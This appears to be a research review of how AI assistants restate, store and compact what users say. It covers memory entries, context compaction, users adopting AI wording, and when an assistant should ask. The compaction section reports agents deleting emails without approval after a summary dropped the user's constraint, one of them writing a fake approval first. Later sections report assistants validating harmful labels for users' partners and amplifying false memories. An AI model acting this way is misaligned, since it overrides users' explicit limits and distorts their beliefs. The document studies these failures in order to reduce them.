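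The table shows a similar effect in the real data, where adding the entries from the same conversation raised the word overlap by seven points but left the support rating unchanged. The ratings are therefore better evidence, though they have a milder version of the same problem. If the history includes "User likes Nirvana", a later entry calling the user a Nirvana fan would look like a paraphrase. This probably didn't happen often, because the average rating was already 4.11 when the judge saw only the user's messages from the conversation.

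### Entries that outlast what the user said

Zaman and Hoque warn that ChatGPT records passing symptoms as lasting traits, and give the example "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The example doesn't show when the user was ill, so a model that reads it six months later may take the cough into account when the user asks about running a marathon, even if the cough cleared up within days.

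The example is plausible, but there is no count of how often this happens. Zaman and Hoque replaced identifying details in their examples with invented ones, and they didn't grade each entry against the message it came from. Their health labels also conflict. The labelling model marked 2,899 of the 7,051 entries as disclosing health information, but scored 5,760 as having no personal health data or purely general content, so at least 1,608 entries got both labels. If the labels are roughly right, ChatGPT was less likely to store symptoms than other health details. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of the conversations that revealed health information, but in only 4% of the health-related entries.

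According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a chat doesn't automatically delete memories saved from it. A user who deletes a conversation may therefore keep a memory entry but lose the only text that could show it was wrong.

Users can avoid some memory entries by phrasing their requests impersonally. Dash and colleagues trained models to suggest such changes, for example replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The new version gives ChatGPT less to store about the user, but it leaves out the urgency, and including that might have led to a better answer.

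Saved memories are no longer ChatGPT's default. In the system OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process reads many conversations and updates a body of memories, and users can read and correct a summary of them. The system is partly meant to fix outdated entries. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But unless the user mentions the trip again, the second sentence is an inference. If the user cancelled the trip, a system that updates entries by the calendar can record a trip that never happened.

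OpenAI evaluates memory on whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. An entry that overstates what the user said could do well on all three. For example, the entry "User likes Nirvana" is easy to recall and apply, and it contains no date that would make it outdated.

Outsiders now have more trouble checking what ChatGPT's memory keeps. *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, relays the company's explanation that the summary doesn't necessarily include every memory. Users can switch back to saved memories, but Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, data exports no longer contain the entries. Both studies relied on exports that did, so their results describe the older system, and outsiders can't easily repeat them on the new one.

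### Compaction and side constraints

Compaction is a more drastic replacement because it affects everything in a session at once. A language model can process only a limited amount of text, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a session nears this limit, the software running the agent replaces the history with a summary written by a model.

The summary is very short compared with the history it replaces. In tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Longer sessions didn't get much longer summaries. One model wrote about 670 tokens for a 10,000-token session and about 860 for a 100,000-token session.

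The prompts for these summaries mostly cover what the agent needs to continue, such as its progress and next steps. The resulting summary can easily omit a side constraint, which is a standing instruction about how to do the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Sarah that they will be late, and to show them every email from now on before sending it. If the agent remembers only the message to Sarah, it can finish that task but still send an email without showing it to the user first.

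### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, the director of alignment at Meta AI reported that an agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction. Wang and colleagues built an experiment to see whether this could happen again.

The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and a set of tools, including one for deleting emails. The user asked it to go through the inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". A script then played the user and encouraged the agent with messages such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion. When the session reached 100,000 tokens, the same model compacted it into a summary. The researchers did this 20 times and continued from each summary with five different phrases, which made 100 sessions.

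| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, when the user repeated the constraint | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was present (8%). Each group of five sessions shared a summary, so these percentages are based on five summaries with the constraint and 15 without it. They are much less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

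In one session, the user asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. The summary replaced the user's request with a different one, which also changed the meaning of the user's next message. Before compaction, "Keep going" was a request for more suggestions, but an agent that has only the new description of the task would read it as permission to delete.

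A summary needs to keep the constraint, but the agent may still not follow it. Repeating the constraint helped, but 13 failures remained. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many constraints summaries keep

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues tested 15 constraints, ranging from using metric units to never opening files in a confidential folder. They placed each constraint in the user's first message in long sessions of ordinary chat, tool use or web research. They then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the compacted text still contained the constraint. In a blind check of 50 cases, GPT-5.4's judgments all matched a person's.

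On average, 17% of the constraints survived, which matches the unweighted average of 24 results ranging from 0% to 98%. Some of these results appear below. The "general" prompt, from Anthropic, is an instruction to write a summary that lets the work continue. The "structured" prompt, from the agent software OpenClaw, includes a heading for constraints and preferences.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
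|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, structured prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The first method was bound to fail because it discards the first message. Six of the 24 results come from this method and another that deletes individual tokens without summarizing. Summaries by open models average about 9%, and those by GPT-5.4 mini about 50%, although its sessions were also twice as long. So 17% isn't a good estimate for any particular assistant.

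The chats were the hardest and most artificial case. The researchers assembled each chat from about 128 separate conversations on related topics, so a constraint from the first message had little to do with most of what followed.

Users can make a summary somewhat more likely to keep a constraint. With gpt-oss-120b and the structured prompt, tool-use summaries kept 36% of the constraints from the first message but 80% of those from the last message before compaction. With the general prompt, opening the constraint with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22%. Repeating a constraint also helped, but the benefit leveled off after about 30 repetitions.

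### Effective retention

A constraint's presence in a summary doesn't show how the agent will behave, so Wang and colleagues also gave a model two possible responses to a request and recorded how often it chose the one that obeyed the constraint. It could do this by luck, or because most people would want that response anyway. Their measure, effective retention, corrects for this:

ER = (C − B) ÷ (U − B)

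- C is the compliance rate after compaction.
- B is the baseline, the rate when the model has the full history but the user never gave the constraint.
- U is the upper bound, the rate when the constraint comes right after the summary, just before the request.

An ER of 1 means that compaction cost nothing compared with the upper bound, and 0 means that the model behaved as if the user had never given the constraint. For gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt on tool-use sessions, C was 58.5%, B was 46.1% and U was 98.3%:

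ER = (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 ÷ 52.2 = 0.238

The model achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement over the baseline, although 58.5% alone would suggest that it followed most of the constraints.

However, the ER formula also counts some loss that compaction didn't cause. When the model had the full history, with the constraint in the first message, it complied only 65.1% of the time. Using that number in place of C gives an ER of 0.364 without any compaction. Models often overlook an instruction that is 100,000 tokens back, and the upper bound excludes this problem because it is measured with the constraint right before the request. Compared with the uncompacted session, compaction preserved 12.4 of 19.0 points, or about 65% of the benefit.

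Another test gives clearer evidence against compaction. For six of the constraints, the model could write any reply or use any tool, instead of choosing between two answers. It complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history but in 31.8% after compaction, slightly more than the 27.8% when the user had never given the constraint.

### Why another study found 81%

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real coding-agent sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. About 81% were preserved.

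Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the feature requirements, which describe what to build. They dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the files it has already written, but a limit such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

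Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted as a constraint. Wang and colleagues excluded the goal of the task from their definition of a side constraint, while more than a third of Salle and colleagues' constraints were feature requirements. If we count only instructions about how to work and limits on changes, the real sessions kept about 64% of them.

The model that writes the summary probably matters even more. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The prompt tells the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept an average of 83% of these three rules, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. This range, from the same kinds of rules in the same test, is about as wide as the gap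 between the studies. Some of it reflects how often each agent compacted, since a summary of an earlier summary can't recover a rule that the earlier one dropped. But the GPT models lost more than one of the three rules in their first summary.

The judges also had different standards. Wang and colleagues told theirs to be strict and to require a stated instruction, while the judge for the real sessions could accept a constraint that the summary "clearly implies". When Salle and colleagues tried a second judge from another company, the share of dropped constraints rose from 19% to 24.5%, so the choice of judge has some effect but can't explain most of the gap.

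Finally, the real users' constraints were about the work in progress and could come at any point before compaction, whereas Wang and colleagues put theirs in the first message of sessions that often had little to do with them. This difference can't be the whole explanation either, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, in sessions where an agent was working on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. The methods were again the open models and the two that don't summarize, which is another reason to suspect that the choice of model matters most.

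Someone choosing an assistant should therefore test the summaries it writes, scoring separately how well they keep instructions about what to build and about how to work. Task performance is a poor substitute for this test, because a summary that omits every rule about how to work may still lead to a finished program. On three long benchmarks, Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

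### When a lost constraint matters

Losing a constraint does no harm if it never comes up again, which was true of half of the constraints dropped in the real coding sessions. Agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that did come up (29%), compared with 26 of 137 constraints that the summaries had kept (19%). On ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a kept rule in 0.3%. Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

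The difference was much larger in the inbox experiment, probably because its constraint was relevant at almost every step and the scripted user kept urging the agent on. Constraints of this kind deserve the most protection because they apply constantly and the effects of breaking them are hard to undo.

Salle and colleagues saved the full history in a file and had the summary state where the file was. This didn't improve performance on the tasks, and they didn't test whether it kept any constraints from being lost. An agent could look up a detail that is obviously missing, but it has no particular reason to search for "don't delete anything" if the summary left that instruction out.

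### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues first added an instruction to the general prompt telling the model to preserve every standing requirement from the user. Retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model, but the summaries still lost most of the constraints.

Their better solution takes the job away from the summary. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, works through these steps:

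1. It reads the new message, with the assistant's previous reply only to make sense of phrases like "do that going forward".
2. It asks whether any instruction would still apply if the user changed the subject several turns later. If this is unclear, it leaves the instruction out.
3. It writes each remaining instruction as one sentence, together with a short piece of the user's text as evidence.
4. It adds the instruction to a list, unless the list already contains it.

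At compaction, the software appends the whole list to the summary. This kept 90.3% of the constraints in the chats, 93.7% in the tool-use sessions and 95.1% in the research sessions. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Because the small model reads only what the user wrote, it needed at most about 13 seconds for a session of 100,000 tokens.

The test favored the small model because the inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", almost exactly the wording it looks for. People are often less clear. "Keep it short" could apply to one email or to all of them, and a model that lists it as a permanent rule adds something the user didn't say. The retention score doesn't penalize such additions, so a developer would also need to count the listed rules that users never intended as permanent.

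The published procedure also has no step for removing a constraint. If the user later writes "you can stop checking with me now", the old instruction stays on the list, and the next summary may leave out the permission. The agent would then go back to asking for approval, which is annoying but far less harmful than deleting emails without it.

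## Whether people adopt the new wording

A user may send an email that an assistant rewrote without thinking of the new words as their own. Similarly, the heavy AI users whose essays about money came out neutral may have kept their original opinions. Researchers who study adoption measure at least four different things, which the birthday example helps to separate.

| Outcome | What happens to "You're hurt that your sister forgot your birthday" |
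|---|---|
| Acceptance | The user lets it stand, or sends a message that contains it |
| Ownership | The user feels that it is their own account of the matter |
| Reuse | A week later, without seeing the restatement again, the user tells a friend about being hurt |
| Changed belief or memory | The user now believes they were hurt, or remembers having said so |

A user can accept "hurt" just to continue the conversation and soon forget it, so acceptance alone doesn't show adoption. The outcomes also don't always occur in sequence. A user might reject the sentence, feel no ownership of it, and still start to wonder whether they were hurt. Reuse and changed beliefs probably matter most in the long run, but they take longer to measure, and most experiments so far have lasted a single session.

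### Accepting the text

Acceptance rates depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had some people write about gratitude with an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for about a second. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", for example, it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." On average, people accepted 12% of these suggestions in letters to a particular person and 18% in private reflections.

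Bui and colleagues describe an earlier study of a system called CoAuthor, in which writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions. Much of the difference probably arose because CoAuthor's writers had asked for each suggestion, while the gratitude writers got theirs without asking. Despite CoAuthor's high acceptance rate, people wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. A report on acceptance should therefore give both the share of suggestions that people accept and the share of the final text that comes from the model.

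People can accept a lot of AI-written text about themselves. Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, had 462 people write a summary for their LinkedIn profile, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4. The model supplied an average of 44% to 60% of the characters in the finished summaries, depending on how the researchers had instructed it. The participants were paid for a short task, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish.

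Some users accept an assistant's wording and send it, but later feel that it wasn't theirs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones. The models flagged about one conversation in 5,500 (0.018%) as showing signs that a user had acted against their own values with the assistant's help. Typically, the user had sent a message drafted by Claude to a partner, an ex or a relative, then came back and wrote something like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

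The method misses anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude, so the true rate is probably higher. Users' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

### Feeling that the text is one's own

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about ownership of a restated personal story. In the summer of 2024, 28 people wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each story in the first person using cognitive reframing, which resembles CRBot's cognitive restructuring. For example, "I'm a complete failure for missing that deadline" might become "It was a setback, but it's an opportunity to learn". Participants answered the same questions after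 writing their story and after reading GPT-4o's version.

| Measure | Average change | People who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions (1–5) | −0.61 | 60.7% |
| Intensity of emotion (1–10) | −1.39 | 75.0% |
| Ownership of the text (1–5) | −1.93 | 78.6% |
| Fit with the current self (1–5) | −1.29 | 67.9% |
| Fit with the self they aspire to be (1–5) | +0.61 | 53.6% |

On average, people felt better after reading a text that seemed less like their own. It was a more accurate description of who they would like to be than of who they were.

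Participants could then edit the rewritten story, and their corrections show what they objected to. One changed a sentence saying they "commit to embrace" their unique identity and values, because committing is hard and the sentence sounded too certain to say out loud. Another corrected part of the story about a five-hour meeting because the model had misinterpreted the original. A third edited a line about getting back in touch with the academic community through online forums and local meetups because it wasn't how they would write. The first sentence was too strong, the second passage was inaccurate, and the third line was mostly in the wrong style, so developers can't tell from a low ownership score which kind of problem to fix.

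Some participants objected to how the model shaped their stories. One wanted to convey how worried she had been until the very last moment, but said the model had given the story a happy ending and "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Checking claims would not easily catch this change, since the ending may well have been happy. Another had written about visa problems that kept him from visiting his family. He dismissed the model's line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk", because he had no control over the real problem.

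Using the first person made some of these changes worse. One participant felt that the model was "putting words in my mouth", but was open to suggestions from another voice as long as it didn't pretend to be them. Others liked the first person, and one said that it felt like hearing his own thoughts and that he didn't feel judged. Developers can't assume that "you" is always safer than "I", although "you" makes it easier to see that someone else is speaking.

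The study had no comparison group, and the first measurement came immediately after participants had written about something stressful, so their mood might have improved within minutes anyway. The fall in ownership was also almost inevitable, because the first rating was of a text they had just written and the second was of one they hadn't written. They gave the second set of ratings before editing anything, so the study doesn't show whether making corrections restores ownership. All but one of the participants were graduate students, none reported a current mental health diagnosis, and each took part in only one session.

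In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model in the role of a writing coach called Emma. Writers had to ask for each suggestion, which was at most one sentence long. Accepted suggestions made up about 28% to 30% of the words in the assisted drafts. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter.

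Everyone wrote the email without AI and the other two texts with it, so these drops could partly reflect the kind of text. People may feel less attached to a proposal for a made-up project than to an email, whoever writes it. The evidence on style is better because the researchers randomly chose half of the participants to get suggestions in their own style. These participants submitted a writing sample, and GPT-4o extracted five characteristics from it, such as tone and formality, for the model to imitate. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than the other participants', and the share of AI text in their drafts was about five percentage points higher.

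So people can use more of a model's text and still feel more ownership of it if it sounds like them. Providing a sample of their own writing may also have made participants feel more involved, apart from any effect on the suggestions. Either way, people's feeling that a text is their own is not evidence that it says what they meant. An assistant that wrote an unsupported claim, such as "I was hurt", in exactly the user's style could make the claim harder to notice.

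The gratitude study found a related gap between two ratings of ownership by its 401 participants. Bui and colleagues compared the assistant that continued people's sentences with one that only asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. The two groups didn't differ significantly when they rated how much the text felt like their own on an ordinary scale. But people who had received questions gave themselves more of the ownership on a slider from "me" to "AI". Both results make sense because someone can feel that a letter to their mother is entirely theirs and still admit that the AI wrote some of it.

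Among people who could accept suggestions, those who accepted more assigned themselves less ownership on the slider (a correlation of −0.43). But how much they accepted was not clearly related to how well they thought the final text matched what they had wanted to say (−0.07). People may accept a sentence because it says what they mean and still credit the AI with writing it. These are only correlations, and someone who had little to say might both accept more suggestions and feel less attached to the result. Still, the difference between the two correlations is a good reason to ask about ownership and accuracy separately.

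### Using the words again

Someone who has adopted a new wording should use it unprompted. There is very little evidence on whether people do, and most of it comes from the session in which they first saw the wording.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) tracked ideas through 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to take one side, suggested text when the writer paused. If it suggested text on a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted. A count of accepted suggestions would miss, for example, a writer who rejects a suggested sentence about loneliness and then writes their own sentence about it.

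Part of the link could arise because the model continues what people have already written, so it tends to suggest topics they were heading towards anyway. But interviews with another 19 writers, who watched replays of their own sessions, suggest the influence is real. They often started evaluating suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then developed whatever they agreed with. They still felt in full control, because they could have changed anything. One of the gratitude writers similarly said they mostly ignored the suggested text, but "it spurred my thought process".

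A participant in Yang and colleagues' study gave an unusually clear account of adopting a word from the model. She had written about a past relationship, and GPT-4o's version used the word "beneficial" to describe it. She said the model "gave me the word" and that she hadn't thought about the relationship that way before. She found this helpful, and it may well have been. But if she later tells a friend that the relationship was or wasn't "beneficial", the friend will have no reason to suspect that the word came from GPT-4o. She was interviewed shortly after reading the text, so we don't know whether she still used the word later.

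Labels for other people are riskier, because those people aren't there to object. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which Claude repeatedly called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "manipulative". Users accepted these labels without much reasoning of their own, and some decided to end relationships because of them. Calling a partner narcissistic is an extreme form of interpretive restatement, because it turns the user's report of what the partner did into a claim about what kind of person the partner is.

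The summaries don't show who used each label first. Words like "toxic" and "narcissistic" are common in online advice about relationships, so many users may have used them first and asked Claude to confirm them. This would fit the study's finding that, when conversations risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common cause was the assistant validating what the user already believed. The assistant would then also be adopting users' wording, and restating their suspicions as assessments.

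Successful adoption is also hard to count with this method. The researchers found no confirmed cases in which users had made value judgments that weren't really their own, but they could detect such a case only if the user recognized the harm in the same conversation. They would miss a user who had completely adopted "narcissistic", because that user would not regret it. For beliefs about facts, the researchers could also look for actions based on a distorted belief, and they found signs of such actions in 0.048% of conversations. Most of those users still held the belief.

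Counselling clients seem to learn their therapists' vocabulary, but, as with AI assistants, researchers can rarely trace a phrase to the person who first said it. To show that a user picked up a word from an assistant, researchers need to know how often similar users would have said it anyway.

### Changing opinions

Experiments that randomly assign people to different assistants can show whether the assistant changed their opinions. In the best-known one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

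People with an assistant that favored social media were about twice as likely as those without AI to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, so they hadn't just let the model write for them. The assistants also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on the task, although less than those who rushed.

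Later in the same session, everyone answered a survey question about whether social media is good for society. Among those who had written without AI, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant. In both assisted groups, opinions moved towards the assistant's position by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was small, but few people were aware of it. Even among people whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed its suggestions were unbalanced, and only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

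*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study published in 2026 and led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose opinions on other issues again moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the change.

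One possible explanation is that people partly work out what they think from what they have just said or written. If so, an edited draft that a user approves and sends might affect them more than a summary they only read, though reading alone can also influence attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those whose results included an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than those whose results had none. Some of them may have learned something new from the summary, which is a good reason to change their minds. A restatement of a user's own message gives them no new information, so it shouldn't change their beliefs for that reason.

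All these experiments used assistants or summaries that took a side, on questions where many people don't have firm views. When an assistant restates a user's feelings about their sister, the user knows the subject much better. People may therefore resist wrong descriptions of themselves more strongly than wrong arguments about social media, but they may not, since feelings are often vague and a confident description may be welcome.

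The LinkedIn experiment is the closest test of this, and its result is weak. Fu and colleagues measured people's sense of control over their lives before and after they wrote their summaries. One version of the assistant wrote warm first-person stories, and another wrote impersonally and stressed outside influences. One unemployed participant's final summary included the sentence "External factors have significantly influenced my career trajectory." But the change in sense of control in each of the three AI groups was not significantly different from the change among people who wrote without AI.

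Sense of control rose by 0.048 points on a five-point scale among employed people and fell by 0.03 among people without a job. Writing about one's career, with or without AI, may encourage people who have a job and discourage those who are looking for one. The experiment lasted about nine minutes and used four general questions, including whether fate often gets in the way of one's plans, so it could easily have missed a change in what people believed about their own careers.

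### Changing memories

The evidence on memory comes mainly from a study of eyewitnesses, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

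Some people answered on a form, and others answered a chatbot that asked the same questions and moved on after each answer. A third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree and elaborate, so if someone said yes to the question about the camera, it replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. Everyone then answered questions about what they remembered. The table shows how often people falsely remembered the five misleading details, immediately and a week later.

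| Earlier questioning | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false details were in the questions, and people who had answered no misleading questions made some of the same errors, so we can't conclude that chatbots' paraphrases give people false memories a third of the time. After a week, the gap between that group and the people who had used the agreeing chatbot had narrowed from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points, because the group that had answered no misleading questions made more errors through ordinary forgetting.

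The comparison most relevant to restatement is between the two chatbots, which asked identical questions. When the agreeing chatbot turned a plain "yes" into a full statement that the robbers had come by car, it restated the person's answer with additions. False memories were 9.6 points more common among people who used this chatbot than among those who used the other one immediately afterward, and 8.4 points more common a week later. Some of that difference presumably arose because what seemed to be a police chatbot told people their answers were correct, which an ordinary paraphrase doesn't do. But a chatbot that tells a user "you're absolutely right" and then adds details does something fairly similar.

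Users can also usually scroll up and check what they wrote, while the witnesses had to rely on their memory of a video. Someone who talks to an assistant aloud, or who can no longer see their earlier messages, may depend on memory as much as the witnesses did. None of this research shows whether a user who said they were "a bit embarrassed", and then read the assistant's restatement that they were "hurt", would later remember having said "hurt".

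### A test of adoption

An experiment could answer this question fairly cheaply by randomly giving people either a near-verbatim or an interpretive restatement and asking them to retell the story later. It might work like this:

1. Each participant writes to an assistant about a minor recent event, then rates how strongly they felt each of about ten emotions.
2. A researcher chooses one plausible interpretation that the message doesn't state, such as "hurt", and writes both restatements. They are about the same length and differ mainly in that interpretation.
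3. A computer randomly decides which restatement the participant sees. The participant can accept, correct or reject it, then rates how far it feels like their own account.
4. A week later, the participant tells another person what happened, in their own words and without seeing the earlier texts.
5. Only then does the participant rate the emotions again, and pick out from a list what they had originally told the assistant.
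6. Coders who don't know which restatement the participant saw mark whether the retelling contains the interpretation, in the same word or another.

Steps 3 to 5 measure all four outcomes separately. The retelling has to come before the question about whether the participant was hurt, because that question would remind them of the word.

The researcher should choose an interpretation for every participant, including those who will see only the near-verbatim version. Some of those people will say they were hurt anyway, and their rate is the baseline. If 30% of the interpretive group and 12% of the near-verbatim group mention being hurt, the effect of the interpretation is 18 percentage points. About 77 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. If the true rates were 20% and 12%, the study would need about 325 people in each group, not counting those who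 don't return after a week.

Rereading "a bit embarrassed" in the near-verbatim restatement may itself make people more likely to repeat the phrase. A third group that gets no restatement would show whether the interpretive version gives people a new idea or the near-verbatim version only reminds them of their original one.

A participant who says "hurt" a week later may have been misled, or the assistant may have found the right word for something they had felt all along, as GPT-4o seems to have done with "beneficial". The last questions help to separate these cases. If someone remembers that the word came from the assistant and thinks it is right, they have made an informed choice. If they are sure that they said it themselves, the restatement has replaced their memory of their own words, even if the word is true. The emotion ratings from the first day can show whether they reported feeling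 hurt before they read the restatement.

The researchers should avoid interpretations that accuse anybody, such as that the sister did it on purpose. At the end, they should also tell participants which words came from the assistant, because the experiment can succeed only if some people come to believe those words.

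## When to infer, quote or ask

Suppose a user tells an assistant that can send emails, "I don't think I can make Thursday. Can you let them know?" The assistant could infer that the user wants to cancel, and write "I have to cancel Thursday's appointment." It could quote the user's first sentence and leave the recipient to work out what it means. Or it could ask the user whether to cancel or look for another day.

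### Why guess, and why not

People expect an assistant to guess. "Let them know" leaves out who "they" are, how to reach them and how apologetic to sound, and a human assistant who asked about all of this would be more trouble than help. Users also dislike delays. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses. In March it promoted GPT-5.4 as delivering what people asked for "with less back and forth".

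Some users couldn't answer a clarifying question. *Hear You in Silence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who speak vaguely often haven't formed clear feelings or intentions yet. Someone who says they are "a bit embarrassed" may find it easier to accept or reject a guess, such as "hurt", than to describe the feeling from scratch.

The best argument for keeping the user's words is that the user is normally the only one in the conversation who knows what they felt or meant. People can be wrong about themselves, but an assistant with two lines of text has much less to go on. A wrong guess may also be impossible to see in the result. If the user wanted to reschedule and the assistant writes an email cancelling instead, the email will look normal.

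The harm from unnecessary questions is hard to compare with the harm from wrong guesses, because users notice every such question and may complain about it, but they can't complain about a wrong guess they never discover. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore tend to make an assistant that asks too little.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, it tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This test is sensible because it is based on what the assistant would do next. Sorting the files into folders is fairly safe on most readings of "clean up", but deleting them is right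 on only one.

In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Under the first principle, the agent still has to infer what the user has implicitly agreed to. The agent that took "Keep going" as permission to delete emails could have concluded that the user had agreed to the deletion. The second principle is more robust because it limits the damage when the inference is wrong.

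OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, listing "faithfulness to human intent" first. According to its announcement, reposted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how the model should understand intent and use judgment in unfamiliar situations. It also covers memory and personalization.

A restatement can be faithful to what a user meant without being faithful to what they said. If the user with the Thursday appointment did want to cancel, "I have to cancel" is faithful to their intent, although it turns a doubt into a decision. That may be exactly right for an email, but it is risky for a memory entry, because a later reader can check the entry against the user's words but not against their intent.

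Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behavior the company intends for Claude, and takes precedence over any guidance that conflicts with it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations, because mechanically following specific rules can work badly in cases nobody anticipated. It reserves absolute rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviors, but acknowledges that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test.

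That trade-off applies to restatements. No rulebook could list every sentence that needs a clarifying question, so assistants have to rely mostly on judgment. But judgment is harder to test. A tester can easily check whether an assistant asked before deleting a file, but to check whether it used good judgment, the tester must first decide what good judgment would have been. Both companies' documents also describe what the companies want their models to do, so they aren't evidence of what the models do.

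### Knowing when to ask

Models rarely asked questions when replying to Reddit posts, but they did in most of their turns when continuing therapy sessions. Neither result shows whether they asked at the right moments.

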